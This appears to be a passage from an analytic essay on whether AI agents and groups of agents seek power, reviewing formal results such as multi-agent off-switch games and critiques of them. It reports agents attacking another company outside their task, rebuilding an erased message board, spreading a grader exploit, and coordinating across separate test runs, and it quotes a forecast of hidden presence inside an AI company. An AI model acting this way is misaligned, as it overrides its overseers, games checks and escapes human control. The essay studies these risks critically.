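The theorem assumes one reward function, one policy and optimal choice, in an environment with fixed rules and a finite number of states. It also assumes that the agent cares about future rewards. If the rooms carried rewards too and the agent cared only about its next step, it would go right just half the time. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relax the assumption of optimal choice. They consider a range of decision-makers, including ones that learn, and find that many are "retargetable", which roughly means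 that changing a setting such as the goal redirects their behaviour. However, their result applies to one decision-maker at a time.

### Thorstad's objections and a qualified defence

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the law matter too.

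Thorstad has three objections to using the theorem as support for the strongest claim:

- **It is mainly about shutdown.** Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense.
- **Counting outcomes proves too much.** Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown outcome with nine harmless ones, such as different ways of counting sheep. The left now has nine of the twelve outcomes, so the same reasoning predicts that agents will go left three times in four. If a sensible agent would see through this trick, the number of outcomes was never a good guide to its behaviour.
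- **An agent acts on its own rewards, not on rearrangements of them.** Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour some crime, but it isn't just luck that the person is decent.

The last objection is the most damaging, because training does not assign goals at random. But training could also make power-seeking goals more common than chance would, so the objection doesn't show that agents are safe. Thorstad thinks language models understand morality too well for extreme misalignment to be likely, and reports that GPT-4o refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answer is weak evidence of what it will do. For example, OpenAI's agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and most carried on.

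*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. Tarsney considers an agent that maximises its expected utility in any finite series of choices and whose goals are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome. Under several definitions, power is useful for most of the goals such an agent could have, so Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the thesis.

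But no such definition can rank every pair of options. If one option leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and another to a choice between C and D, an observer can't rank them without knowing what the agent wants. Prediction gets easier as an agent comes closer to absolute power, because an option that lets it bring about any outcome is at least as good as every alternative, whatever its goal. Two booksellers' pricing programs are far from absolute power, so this version of the thesis predicts little about them.

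### Replacing the agent with a group

If all the members of a group share a reward, the group can be treated as one large agent whose moves are the members' combined moves. The theorem then applies if the group finds the best combined policy, which a shared reward doesn't guarantee. Suppose two agents each get 0.4 if both go left and nothing if they split up. If both go right, they reach the right-hand room, where the best outcome is worth 0.9 to each. An agent that expects its partner to go left should go left too, so they can get stuck at 0.4.

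If the agents' rewards differ, the group's total resources may just be the sum of what each agent acquires, with no shared goal involved. If 100 agents each face a separate copy of the original choice, and going right means renting a machine, they rent 75 machines on average. Removing one agent lowers the expected total by 0.75, so the agents' individual choices explain the whole total.

When agents share an environment, each also changes what the others can gain. If rivals have already taken two of the three outcomes on the right, going right offers no more options than going left. The apple-harvesting agents in Perolat and colleagues' experiments responded to scarcity by shooting each other, so they sought resources as competing individuals rather than as a group.

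Competition between groups could favour those that hold resources in reserve, even if no member aims to do so. If groups with reserves survived each interruption 90% of the time and groups without them 50% of the time, 59% of the first kind and only 3% of the second would remain after five interruptions. Most surviving groups would then have reserves, but this pattern would last only if something, such as shared notes or the models' weights, passed the habit of keeping reserves on to new members.

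Jørgensen and colleagues tested when it is useful to treat a group as one agent. They simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, changed the citizens' preferences, and tried to predict each country's new level as if the country were a single agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this method reduced the prediction error by 89% when countries adopted the median vote, but made predictions 9% worse when a randomly chosen citizen decided. How a group combines its members' preferences therefore affects whether it behaves like an agent.

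They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group is not an agent in any meaningful sense if every member follows a rule that stays the same whatever changes around it. Two pricing programs that experimenters have frozen after training seem to be such a group. The programs may punish a price cut, but they can't adjust their strategies if a change in the market makes the high price unprofitable.

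### What a price-fixing market lacks

Jørgensen and colleagues' test is behavioural, so they allow that even a market of buyers and sellers might count as a collective agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit ask for more in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. For them, any agent must have:

1. beliefs, or other states that represent how things are
2. aims, or other states that specify how things should be
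3. the ability to act on the two together, so that it intervenes when the world doesn't match its aims

A group needs some way of forming beliefs and aims of its own from those of its members, and of keeping them consistent. Majority voting can fail to do this. Suppose three agents will rent a machine only if it is both necessary and affordable:

| | Necessary? | Affordable? | Rent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
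| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each agent's own answers are consistent. The group could remove the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and letting the decision follow from the answers. It would then rent the machine, although two of its three members were against it. A group that uses an ordinary voting rule can thus end up with an aim that most of its members don't share.

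A price-fixing market has no such procedure, and the group as a whole has no beliefs or aims. Each seller has its own estimates of what each price will earn, and nothing reconciles them if they disagree. The high price returns after rivals respond to a price cut, but this isn't enough to show that the market meets the third condition. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiment, rivals usually cut their prices after a price increase too, and a group that aimed at higher joint profit would have had reason to follow the increase.

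Sellers that agree on a minimum price by email come closer to having a single goal, because they have stated a common aim. OpenAI's agents came closer still, with shared notes and rules about ownership and vetoes. Even so, an agent could ignore a request to wait, and the group had no settled way of choosing its goals.

### Agents that accept an off switch alone but not together

A group can also escape human control without having a goal as a group. The relevant model builds on a single-agent result from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017). The agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. An agent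 that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to leave them in charge. Researchers call an agent that accepts this kind of correction corrigible.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) adds a second agent and a human who sometimes makes mistakes. If an agent expects its action to be worth μ, with a standard deviation of σ, it waits for the human only if μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β), where β measures how error-prone the human is. Outside those limits, the agent is confident enough to decide for itself. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5.

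In the main example, two agents who care only about the firm's profit each control one advertising campaign and answer to the same manager. If both campaigns run, the profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. If the other agent is off, each prefers to wait for the manager, though only by 0.49 to 0.48. The table shows what the agents expect to earn when both are on, with agent 1's figure first; switching off is always worse.

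| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can gain slightly by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, and neither gains by going back to waiting. Both have now overridden the manager, and both expect less than if they had both waited. Waiting is risky for an agent because the manager might run only the other campaign, which that agent expects to lose money.

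If the two campaigns' profits simply add up, agents that would wait alone also wait together, because the other campaign adds the same amount to each of an agent's options. But a small departure from simple addition can break this result. Suppose running both campaigns brings in an extra 0.15. An agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign would wait if it were alone. If it expects the other to launch, its own launch is worth 0.55, which is above the limit, so it launches too. This can happen even if the agents agree about everything. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond report similar failures with many other ways of combining the payoffs.

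The agents in this model choose simultaneously, can't communicate and don't update their beliefs. The authors acknowledge that communication might let them agree to wait. The differences in the advertising example are very small, so the model proves that the problem can arise but not that it is common. It shows that testing each agent separately for willingness to accept correction is not enough, even when all the agents want the same thing as their overseer.

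### Whether groups become more ambitious

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, argues that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument has three parts, which Anderson calls formation, drift and selection. Anderson describes the evidence from the OpenAI incident as mixed, but expects the tendencies to strengthen as agents become more capable.

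Ambitious agents may be overrepresented when a group forms, because they need more resources and so are more likely to fail alone and look for help. OpenAI's agents did mostly look for help after getting stuck, but on impossible tasks rather than ambitious ones. Anderson replies that more capable agents will get stuck less often on modest goals. That seems right, but greater capability doesn't help with impossible tasks, and ambitious agents may still be a minority of those that get stuck. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents have ambitious goals and 9 of those get stuck, along with 2% of the other 990. A group made up of the stuck agents would have 9 ambitious members and about 20 ordinary ones. Ambitious agents would make up 31% of the group, compared with 1% of the population, but most members would still have modest goals.

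If agents' goals drift and they occasionally acquire new ones, ambitious goals might spread further because they give the agents that hold them more reason to seek influence. Anderson calls this step more speculative and concedes that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily after accounting for how hard agents try to spread them. The OpenAI group kept its narrow aim.

A Google DeepMind study suggests that shortcuts spread easily. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working together on 71 open mathematics problems and had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and 27 minutes later they had "solved" the other 34. Some agents were reluctant at first, but adopted it under competitive pressure. Unlike a larger goal, a shortcut immediately benefits any agent that copies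 it.

The OpenAI agents' methods escalated from asking for ideas to attacking another company. This is the best argument that their goals drifted, but instrumental convergence predicts the same escalation for agents with a fixed goal and growing opportunities. Escalation could be dangerous even without drift. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, worries about a further jump in ambition. In a passage quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, Cotra expects that within about six months frontier agents will be able to maintain a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and suggests that they could then recruit newer models and try to align them with the group's interests. Cotra is forecasting a capability and a possible motive, not describing what the 2026 group wanted.

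Anything that removes groups, whether monitoring or routine clean-up, leaves behind those that are hardest to remove. Anderson points out that agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI erased the first one, and infers that surviving groups will be more covert and persistent, "and thus more ambitious". The step from persistence to ambition is the weakest, because a modest habit of sharing answers can persist as well as an ambitious plan, and a group that takes little is less likely to attract attention. The erased board is also weak evidence of selection, since there were no rival groups to compare. Anderson adds that accounts of the incident will enter future training data and could encourage imitation, but doesn't expect a large effect.

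OpenAI believes the agents banded together because they were trained to delegate. Anderson would find that less worrying than if models had learned a general strategy because it helps with many tasks, which would be closer to instrumental convergence. A developer could change the training, but a strategy that helps with almost any task would probably return. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also used public code repositories to coordinate across supposedly separate test runs. Anthropic probably uses similar training, so this second case doesn't settle which explanation is right.
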